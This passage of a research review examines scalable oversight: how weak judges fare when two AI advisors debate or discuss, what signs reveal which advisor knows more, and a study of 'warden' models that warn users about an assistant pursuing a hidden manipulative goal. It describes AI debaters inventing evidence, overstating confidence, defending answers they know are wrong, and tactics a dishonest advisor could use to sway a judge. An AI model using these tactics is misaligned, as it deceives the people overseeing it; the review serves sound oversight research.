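| Right | Persistence | Overthinking |
| Wrong | Stubbornness | Recovery |

If one consultant persists and the other recovers, they agree on the right answer, which Jiang and colleagues call truth consensus. If one overthinks and the other is stubborn, they agree on the wrong answer, an agreement trap. If both keep their answers or they swap answers, the disagreement continues. If they still disagree after the last turn, the session ends in disagreement collapse.

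### When discussion should beat debate

Let *T* be the probability that the consultants agree on the right answer, *W* that they agree on the wrong one, and *D* that they still disagree at the end. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer and otherwise picks one of the two on offer, choosing correctly with probability *j*. The judge's accuracy is then about

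*T* + *j* × *D*.

In debate nobody can switch, so accuracy is just *j*. If *j* is the same in both protocols, a little algebra shows that discussion is better when

*T* / *W* > *j* / (1 − *j*).

Discussion helps a judge who can only guess between two answers whenever the consultants agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. For discussion to help a judge who picks the right side in 80% of debates, they must agree on the right answer more than four times as often as on the wrong one.

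Jiang and colleagues state a theorem that consultants can't be guaranteed to help unless at least one of them is more capable than the judge. For example, two poor consultants might always settle on the first one's answer, which is right half the time. A judge who would be right more often alone does worse by accepting that answer. Another of their theorems, which follows from the formula for accuracy, is that the judge's own ability hardly matters if the consultants almost always agree.

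The remaining theorem is that discussion beats debate for a weak enough judge if both consultants are well calibrated. Its proof has a gap because it measures calibration by comparing a consultant's confidence in the right answer with whether the consultant chooses that answer. A consultant that is always certain of the wrong answer, and chooses it, therefore gets a perfect calibration score. The proof would work if both consultants ended up confident in the right answer, but that assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to show. Experiments are needed to determine whether *T* exceeds *W*.

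### What the consultants and judges did

Jiang and colleagues took difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 on which exactly one of two consultants was initially right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the consultants and got only 19.6% right on their own. All these models are well behind the current frontier.

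The table shows averages over the two judges. In the separate-advice column, the judge read arguments from both consultants, neither of whom saw the other's arguments.

| Consultants (weaker, stronger) | Questions | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 40% | 60% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 31% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
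| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 36% | 64% | 57% | 40% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 35% | 65% | 56% | 58% | 76% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 32% | 68% | 55% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 61% | 53% | 37% | 61% |
| Average | | 35.4% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate performed poorly. Choosing between the consultants' answers at random would have given 50% accuracy. Always following the stronger consultant would have given 64.6%, slightly higher than disagreement resolution. Discussion beat the stronger consultant only on GPQA.

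A judge may not know which consultant is stronger, though. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested a balanced set of questions on which each consultant was right about half the time, so always following either one would have given about 50% accuracy. Across the twelve combinations of judge, consultants and benchmark, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. The disagreement resolution result is better evidence that the discussion itself helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, since the judge couldn't have gained by favouring one model.

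Debate did better with stronger judges. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge on each benchmark, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger judges.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The consultants reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed sessions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of these. More than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. In one respect this is worse for the judge than open disagreement, because before the discussion the judge knew that the answer was in doubt.

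The frequencies of the four moves show why this happened. The table gives the share of turns in which each consultant switched, split by whether its answer was right at the start of the turn.

| Consultant | Switched away from a right answer | Switched away from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

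The weaker model in each pair switched answers more often, as the exchange test would predict for a less-informed advisor. But GPT-4o switched just as readily when it was right as when it was wrong, so its switches gave almost no information about the correct answer. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 were more selective about when they switched, and their discussions were more useful to the judge.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest. They argue that dishonest consultants would damage debate and disagreement resolution about equally, but this seems doubtful. In disagreement resolution, a consultant who wants the wrong answer to win only has to refuse to change its answer until the other gives in, whereas in debate the right answer at least reaches the judge. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71% when consultants were told to be agreeable, were told to resist agreement, or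 had their most persuasive draft chosen from up to four, but none of these consultants was trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

### A widening gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success in debate depends on the strength of the judge and the debaters. They took each model's general strength from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Each model got one Elo rating as a judge, for finding the right answer, and another as a debater, for preventing judges from finding it. The debates ran for three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

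On three of the four datasets, models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at defeating judges. On the fourth, general ability made little difference in either role. As usual with Elo ratings, the judge's chance of success depends only on the difference between its rating and the debaters'.

When all debaters have the same rating, widening the gap between them and the judge lowers the chance of success if the judge gets weaker, but not if the debaters get stronger. This is encouraging for a judge of fixed ability who faces increasingly strong debaters, though 20 questions per dataset is a small sample.

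Engels and colleagues also estimated what would happen in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The estimated chance that every step succeeds falls as the gap between the first and last models grows. At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the chance is 51.7% with the best number of steps, compared with 50% for guessing. The 400-point estimate is an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

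In this study, as in Carro and colleagues' work, the gap is between the judge and the debaters, whereas some of Khan and colleagues' matches had a gap between the two debaters.

### Keeping only what both advisors accept

Advisors can talk until they agree, instead of having a judge choose between them. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that this can lose information. They treat the search for consensus as a filter that passes on the points of agreement and drops the rest. By Blackwell's argument, an ideal judge who sees the full discussion can't do worse than one who sees only the filtered version, and does strictly better if the dropped disagreements would sometimes change the verdict.

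With nested information, where one advisor knows everything the other knows and more, keeping only what both can confirm can remove evidence the judge needs. Both software reviewers can confirm what the code shows, but only one can confirm what the logs show. The filter therefore leaves the judge with only the evidence from the code, and the average squared loss rises from 0.06 to 0.16. Agreement does no harm if the code-only reviewer adopts the other's estimate, but then that reviewer has to accept something it can't check.

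Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate for finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In competitive debate, the models defended opposing verdicts. In consensus-seeking debate, they revised their verdicts towards agreement. In collaborative debate, they added missing evidence, conceded good points, and left unresolved disagreements for the judge to see. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge where the protocol needed one. The scores are F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to finding every mistake.

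| Models | First model alone | Second model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 77.3 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

When the two models were about equally good, seeking consensus did slightly better than either model alone. Adding the much weaker Mistral Small to GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by four points. Chen and colleagues say unequal pairs scored close to the average of the two models, with the stronger one abandoning correct judgments. In these ten runs, however, the scores were closer to the stronger model's, so one pair did lose points, but fewer than that description suggests. Competitive debate did far worse,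 and debaters often invented evidence or overstated their confidence.

Discussion can do as much harm as good even between copies of one model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared debate with a majority vote among three separate answers, using two small models and 300 questions that required combining several facts.

| Model | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
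|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 27 | 33 |

Debate was safest when all three votes differed, correcting 16 of Llama's answers and changing only 2 from right to wrong. But 17 of Llama's 47 corrections came on questions where the three votes had been unanimous. (Hu and colleagues put this share at 66%, but their figure includes two-to-one votes.) A judge who starts a discussion only when the advisors disagree will therefore miss some mistakes that discussion could have corrected.

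### Do teams follow the member who knows most?

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one member of a team extra information and checked whether the team used it. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds, then each gave a final answer, and the majority decided. In two tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after an accident, on the Moon in one task and at sea in the other. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president.

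In the student election, every agent got the same shared facts, which pointed to the wrong candidate. One agent also got all the hidden facts, so it knew everything the others knew and more. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team that didn't know who the expert was | Team that knew | Team of four experts |
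|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

In the election, a team with one fully informed member did worse than a random ranking of the four candidates, which has an average error of 5, unless the team knew who that member was. Teams made up entirely of experts did about as well as one expert alone, so the poor result can't be explained by talking simply adding noise.

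In the conversations, the less-informed agents proposed compromises. If the expert ranked a heating unit low and others wanted it higher, someone would suggest a place in between. On the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more the others deferred to the expert. Even when the prompt named the expert and instructed agents to start from its ranking and change it only for clear reasons, they drifted away from it. Teams of eight fell further short of the expert than smaller teams did, an effect the paper calls expertise dilution.

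The voting rule also explains part of the failure. An expert who holds firm against three others still loses the vote, while a judge could side with one advisor. Compromise also has an advantage, because the team's results barely suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team with the worst possible ranking.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using expertise, not identifying it. Their results are more mixed on standard benchmarks, where they tested different and stronger models. For these benchmarks, they used the correct answers to determine which model did best on each question, and treated that model as the "expert".

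| Benchmark | Best single model | Team that didn't know who the expert was | Team that knew | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% is measured against the last column, which gives credit whenever any team member is right. Teams that weren't told who the expert was scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams who the expert was closed more than half of the gap to the last column, so the larger problem on these benchmarks was not knowing whom to follow.

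### When nobody knows that their information differs

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of group decision tasks in which each agent has a private clue. Psychologists call these hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

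In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out escape over the bridge only when combined. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents were right 1% of the time before discussion and 23% after it. Human groups improved from 13% to 39%. When given all the facts from the start, the agents were right 73% of the time and people 60%.

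Nobody told the agents that their information might differ. They could combine private facts once someone had mentioned them, but they rarely asked for facts that hadn't come up. A lightweight structured communication protocol improved the results substantially. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) also found that exploration helps a model that must act on what better-informed models tell it. The listening model recovered more easily from noisy messages than from inaccurate or irrelevant ones.

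These failures matter for nested information because an advisor that doesn't know it has extra evidence has no reason to mention it. It will also fail the prediction test, since it will expect the other advisor to report the same number it does. But no agent in HiddenBench has all the evidence, so a judge there would have no single agent to follow.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments gives one of two advisors strictly more documents and has an outside judge choose an answer without knowing which advisor has more. Pappu and colleagues' election task comes closest, but the team decides by vote, without an outside judge. In debates about a hidden text, such as those in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), both debaters have read the text.

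A direct test would use two copies of one model, so that the advisors differed in information but not in ability. Each case would have a basic file, an additional file and a known outcome. The experimenter would shuffle the labels "advisor 1" and "advisor 2" for every case, and include some cases that aren't nested:

| Advisor 1 reads | Advisor 2 reads | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code and logs | Follows advisor 2 |
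| Code and logs | Code | Follows advisor 1 |
| Code | Code | Repeats their shared estimate |
| Code | Logs | Combines the two reports |

Without the last row, a judge could do well by assuming that one advisor has all the information, and the experiment would not show how much harm that assumption does when it is wrong. The additional file should also reverse the conclusion suggested by the basic file in a good share of cases. Otherwise the judge could succeed by trusting whichever advisor sounded more certain.

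Before involving a judge, the experimenter should check that the model's squared loss is lower with both files than with one, since a model may fail to use the additional file.

In the honest condition, the advisors would report their actual estimates. The judge might hear only the two reports, or also the advisors' predictions of each other, or a discussion between them. In the persuasive condition, each advisor would try to get the judge to accept its answer, and the better-informed one would defend the wrong answer half the time. The experimenter should report results separately for when that advisor defends the right answer and when it defends the wrong one, because an average could hide complete failure in one of the two cases.

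In the nested cases, the judge's score would be regret, measured from the estimate that the better-informed advisor gives when it has no reason to persuade anyone. Where each advisor has a different file, regret should be measured from the estimate of a third copy that reads both. Since a regret of zero may be out of reach, a fairer standard is the best possible combination of the advisors' reports. The experimenter can estimate it from a separate set of cases by grouping similar pairs of reports and averaging the better-informed advisor's honest estimate in each group. A judge who does better than this standard must be getting information from the arguments, while one who does worse is misusing the reported numbers.

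The experiment would need to be fairly large. If judges pick the better-informed advisor 55% of the time when the two conflict, the result will be two standard errors above chance only after about 400 conflicts. In the software example, the logs move the estimate to the other side of 1/2 in two releases out of seven. At that rate, 400 conflicts would require about 1,400 nested cases for each condition. This is practical with AI judges. With human judges, the experimenter would probably have to select cases where the advisors conflict, which would make conflicts look more common than they are in practice.

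## Which signs show who knows more, and do judges read them correctly?

A judge who hears two conflicting advisors once, with no record of their past answers, has to rely on how they behave. Researchers have studied several signs the judge might use, but much of this work concerns people, and little of it concerns advisors with nested information.

### A layperson facing two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence and finds a difficulty with each:

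1. The experts' arguments. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson can't check them. But the layperson can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing, and Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of greater knowledge. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, which a coached witness can also give.
2. Agreement from other experts. A guru's followers agree with him about everything, so their agreement adds nothing to his word.
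3. Credentials and ratings. These rest on the agreement of the experts who award them, so they have the same weakness.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company funding. But Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do if both experts may be biased, or if the layperson can't tell which one is.
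5. Track records. Someone who can't answer questions in a field seems unable to mark an expert's past answers either. Goldman replies that some answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these signs, though he admits a juror rarely has one to consult. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts his reasons for assessing the experts instead of the issue, but argues for giving up on the problem.

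Credentials and interests are even less useful for choosing between two copies of one AI model. The copies have the same developer, training and benchmark scores, even if only one has read the test logs.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second expert's agreement counts. If the first expert supports a claim and the second does too, the second expert's support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

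P(second supports it | first supports it, claim true) / P(second supports it | first supports it, claim false).

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If that expert supports the claim, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1. If an equally good expert who works independently also supports it, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second supporter is instead a follower who echoes the first expert 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

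Under nested information, the less-informed advisor is in the follower's position, since its report adds nothing to the better-informed advisor's.

AI advisors can also lose their independence by talking. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a small open model answer questions over several rounds. In debate, the copies read each other's answers and reasoning. In a control condition, they reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right, their votes are worth about

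3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent votes. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, three debating copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, across the three models tested. Copies that worked alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Even after three rounds, debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than working alone did. A judge who wants agreement to mean something should therefore collect the answers before the advisors talk.

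### Stated confidence

More evidence usually justifies more confidence, but not always. In the software example, the reviewer who has the logs is the more confident one on only five of the seven releases.

People use confidence to judge who knows more, and this works well if everyone wants the same outcome. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, gave one member of each pair strong evidence and the other weak evidence. The two could talk but couldn't see each other's evidence. They earned the most if both chose the right answer, half as much if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

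In the first experiment, the evidence was a police composite picture, which the pair had to match to one of nine photographs. In the other two, they had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The third experiment also compared talking face to face with instant messaging.

| Task | Average confidence, strong evidence | Average confidence, weak evidence | Partner with strong evidence prevailed | Partner with weak evidence prevailed |
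|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70 | 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 84 | 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, two ways of talking | 82 | 71 | 85% | 10% |

The conversations made a large difference. People who saw only the weak composites, with no partner to consult, chose the right face 7% of the time. After talking to a partner with strong evidence, they chose it 60% of the time. (Participants rated their confidence after the conversation, so the ratings understate how unsure the partner with weak evidence was at the start.)

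People conveyed confidence as well by instant message as face to face, which suggests that words matter more than tone or expression. Partners with strong evidence were also the first to suggest an answer 73% of the time. But people who suggested answers first also tended to prevail when their own evidence was weak, as did people with dominant personalities.

An AI advisor competing to win can easily state any level of confidence and answer first. In Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, models often overstated their confidence. People are poor at guarding against this. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two fictional financial advisors, one fairly well calibrated and the other overconfident. They tended to prefer the overconfident one, and confidence affected how knowledgeable each advisor seemed.

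People's preference for confident witnesses can reverse once they see a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In the British Psychological Society's account, people who heard from two witnesses to a car accident at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people believed the less confident one more.

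Losing some trust in a confident advisor after it makes an error is sensible. A calibrated advisor who says 95% is wrong one time in twenty. An overconfident advisor who is right only 70% of the time when it says 95% is wrong six times as often, so one error multiplies the odds that the advisor is overconfident by six. But the judge has to see the error, and may never see one if the advisor answers a single question about logs the judge can't read.

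Other people's reactions can also inflate confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness who hesitantly picked out a suspect might sound certain in court after a police officer said the choice was right. Confidence is informative only when a witness first makes an identification, according to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, a summary of their findings. It therefore makes sense for a judge to record each AI advisor's confidence before that advisor sees another's answer or learns what the judge thinks.

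### Details that the judge can check

The clearest sign is a detail that only the better-informed advisor could know, such as a line from the test logs, provided the judge can verify it. A less-informed advisor might guess a plausible detail, like the name of a test, so the judge should ask for something harder to guess, like how long that test took.

Checking evidence matters because language models can easily invent it. If an advisor cites ten lines of the logs and has made up five, a judge who checks three at random will find at least one invented line 92% of the time. If only one is false, three random checks will find it just 30% of the time, and the argument may depend on that line. It is therefore better to check the decisive citations first and then a random few of the rest.

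Even a true detail doesn't show that the advisor's conclusion is honest, and silence about the logs doesn't show that it hasn't read them.

Details can also distract people from a better sign. In Pulford and colleagues' faces task, pairs discussed ears, eyebrows and earrings at length, and the partner with strong evidence prevailed less often than in the shapes tasks. Pulford and colleagues think people rely less on confidence when they have more to discuss. But the faces task was also harder, with nine options instead of two.

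### Consistent answers under questioning

An advisor who has read the logs can answer further questions from them, while one who is making things up has to keep each new answer consistent with the earlier ones. But an honest reviewer who has read only the code will say 20% however often the judge asks, so consistency isn't evidence of greater knowledge. A language model can also reread its earlier answers, which makes it easier to keep an invention consistent. The judge can prevent this by putting the same questions to separate copies of the advisor that can't see each other's replies.

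Inconsistency is hard to interpret too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four language models 300 moral and other contested questions, then asked them again in different words. On 155 of the questions, at least one model gave inconsistent answers, even though there was nothing for the models to hide.

Questioning is more useful when each question has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculate how many such checks a person needs in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. This claim amounts to a list of requirements, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organizer repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the original records.

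Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organizer carries out perfectly. With 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99, since there may be only one conflict to find. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organizer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these numbers, over all the passed checks, has fallen to a chosen limit δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to the questions. The proof treats the checks as a bet that the claim is true. The organizer starts with a stake of 1 and, after each passed check, divides it by that check's number. If the claim is false, the stake can't grow on average, so it reaches 1/δ with probability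 at most δ.

The number of checks can be very large. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and a limit of 5%, each passed check multiplies the product by 0.991. The organizer therefore needs 332 passed checks, but Zhang and colleagues allow time for only 20.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the AI system may cite the wrong record or the organizer may misread it. For example, if *q* is 0.2 and the person carries out about 98% of checks correctly, the review needs 2 to 11 checks to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

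Several small checks can be safer than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick random tests on the claimed product. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. With their assumed rates of human error, the full multiplication could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, and the five tests 3.3%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is slightly lower with the five tests, 91% against 94%. Nobody has measured these human error rates, and the full multiplication could be the safer check if it were a little easier.

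They also report tests in which one language model questioned another, the advisor, about its answers, with no formal rule for when to accept them. The last column shows the rate at which the questioner accepted right answers divided by the rate at which it accepted wrong ones, counting only answers that the advisor never changed.

| Advisor, questioner | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
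|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

The ratio of 12.2 is uncertain because GPT-5.4-mini accepted only two wrong answers. In the two Claude rows, surviving Haiku's questions was good evidence that an answer was right on GPQA Diamond but no evidence on the harder exam, perhaps because Haiku didn't know enough to ask the right questions.

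In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model. That difference could be chance. These low rates are encouraging for a weak judge facing a better-informed advisor that lies, but the test used only the easier questions, where Haiku was already good at catching honest mistakes.

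### Who changes position

If two honest advisors see each other's reports and know which of them has seen more, only the less-informed one should change its answer. Language models also change their answers for other reasons. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4o abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often.

Batra and colleagues tested whether models decide to change their answers before writing out their reasoning. They took responses in which a model had changed its answer, removed the written reasoning, and made the model answer immediately after reading the messages. Qwen3.5-9B had already switched at that point in 65% of the cases from debate, compared with 22% of the cases where it worked alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma 4 E4B. The explanation a model gives for changing its answer is therefore often a justification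 for a choice it has already made, and a judge shouldn't assume it gives the real reason.

They also tested the effects of the other copies' answers and reasoning separately. For Qwen, seeing only the answers typically multiplied the odds of adopting a rival answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. An advisor that knew it was less informed would need only the better-informed advisor's numerical answer. These models respond more to reasoning, so an articulate but ignorant advisor could sway them.

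How a prompt describes a message also affects the odds that a judge accepts the message's answer. The table shows the typical factor by which each change multiplied those odds.

| Change to the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor wrote it, instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| The author has a strong track record, instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
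| The reader itself wrote it, instead of another agent | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The models gave more weight to a track record than to status, as Goldman would recommend. But the record was only a phrase in the prompt, and an invented one would have had the same effect. Judging by the last row, a model may hold its position because the prompt labels an answer as its own, even if it has no better evidence than the other advisor.

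An advisor that wants to mislead the judge can exploit this sign by refusing to change its position when it knows less, or by pretending to be convinced when it knows more.

### Persuasive arguments

An advisor who knows more has more to say and can prepare for objections. When information is nested, meaning that one advisor knows everything the other knows, the better-informed advisor knows in advance what evidence the other can use. This is why Goldman thinks unanswered objections are worth noticing.

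Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue better for what they already believe. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers and treated each model's usual answer as its belief. The models debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their own belief than when they argued against it, and the same was true in consultancy.

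If this holds for questions of fact, it could help a judge notice that an advisor is lying, but not choose between two honest advisors. The reviewer who has read only the code sincerely believes 20%, and can argue for it with as much conviction as the other reviewer argues for 70%.

The effect is also hard to see in the arguments themselves. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model without knowing which ones matched that model's belief, and it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may take more effort and so be more elaborate, as people's lies sometimes are. A judge who counts examples and citations may therefore favour the advisor that doesn't believe what it is saying.

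Much of the apparent persuasion had little to do with the debaters. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, so its own opinion probably decided many of them. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Having both debaters submit their arguments at the same time removes that advantage.

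In some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. When the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, they often chose the judge's side. A judge who wants to know what an advisor thinks should therefore not reveal their own opinion.

### Compromise, averaging and choosing

Even when people can see which of two sources is more confident, they rarely adopt its answer outright. In two experiments in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, participants made an estimate and could revise it after seeing someone else's:

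| Response | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 72% | 60% |
| Kept their own estimate | 19% | 30% |
| Copied the other estimate | 9% | 8% |

Most compromises stayed closer to the participant's own estimate. Participants were most likely to give the other estimate at least half the weight when they were unsure and the other person was confident. So they took confidence into account, but usually too little for a case where the other person has seen everything they have.

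Psychologists use the term "equality bias" for the tendency to give partners' opinions similar weight even when one partner knows more. The teams in Pappu and colleagues' experiments showed something like it when they chose a ranking between the expert's and everyone else's.

Compromise is often the right policy, though. Suppose two advisors' estimates have no systematic bias and their errors are unrelated. Let *r* be the worse advisor's average squared error divided by the better advisor's. With the better advisor's squared error as the unit, averaging the two estimates gives an error of

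(1 + *r*) / 4.

A judge who follows one advisor, and picks the better one with probability *p*, has an average error of

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Choosing beats averaging only if *r* is above 3 and

*p* > (3*r* − 1) / (4(*r* − 1)).

| Worse advisor's squared error, relative to the better one's | How often the judge must pick the better advisor for choosing to win |
|---|---|
| 3 times or less | Choosing never wins |
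| 4 times | 92% |
| 9 times | 81% |
| 100 times | 76% |
| The better advisor makes no error | 75% |

If the judge measures errors from the answer that all the evidence supports, nested information belongs in the last row, where the 75% matches the result of the formula for *q*. Equality bias does little harm when two advisors have separate evidence of similar quality, but it does a lot of harm when one advisor has all the evidence the other has and the judge can read the signs well.

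Pulford and colleagues' study of pairs gives a rough idea of how well people can tell who knows more. When the partners agreed on a shape, they had followed the one with strong evidence about 90% of the time, well above 75%, but for faces they did so only 66% of the time. The pairs were choosing between options, not making numerical estimates. Both partners were also trying to help, so a judge whose advisors are competing to win should expect to do worse.

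### An AI system that warns the user

A judge can also ask a third AI system to watch the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy, and decided how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For roughly half of the participants, a second model called a warden read the conversation and could send the participant private warnings but couldn't block anything.

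The assistant with a hidden goal got its way in 65.4% of decisions without a warden and 30.4% with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for the fund, the strategy and the coding assistant. It fell by 19 points for the job candidate, which could have been due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. With honest assistants, the share of people who made the appropriate choice fell by 8.6 points. In hiring, for example, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. If every bad decision is equally costly, a warden does more good than harm only when the share of assistants with a hidden goal is above

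8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%.

The true threshold may be lower, because some of the lost decisions did no damage. People who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

A warden doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches. In the experiment with people, the warden was an older model than the assistant. In simulated conversations between AI systems, Wachowiak and colleagues found that even wardens much weaker than the manipulative model reduced its success by an average of 21.2 points.

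This probably works because many manipulative tactics are visible in the conversation. But the conversation doesn't show what evidence is missing, so if a reviewer has read the logs and calmly reports the 20% that the code alone supports, a warden that hasn't read them has nothing to warn about.

### How the signs compare

The ratings in this table are for a judge who has no record of the advisors' past answers.

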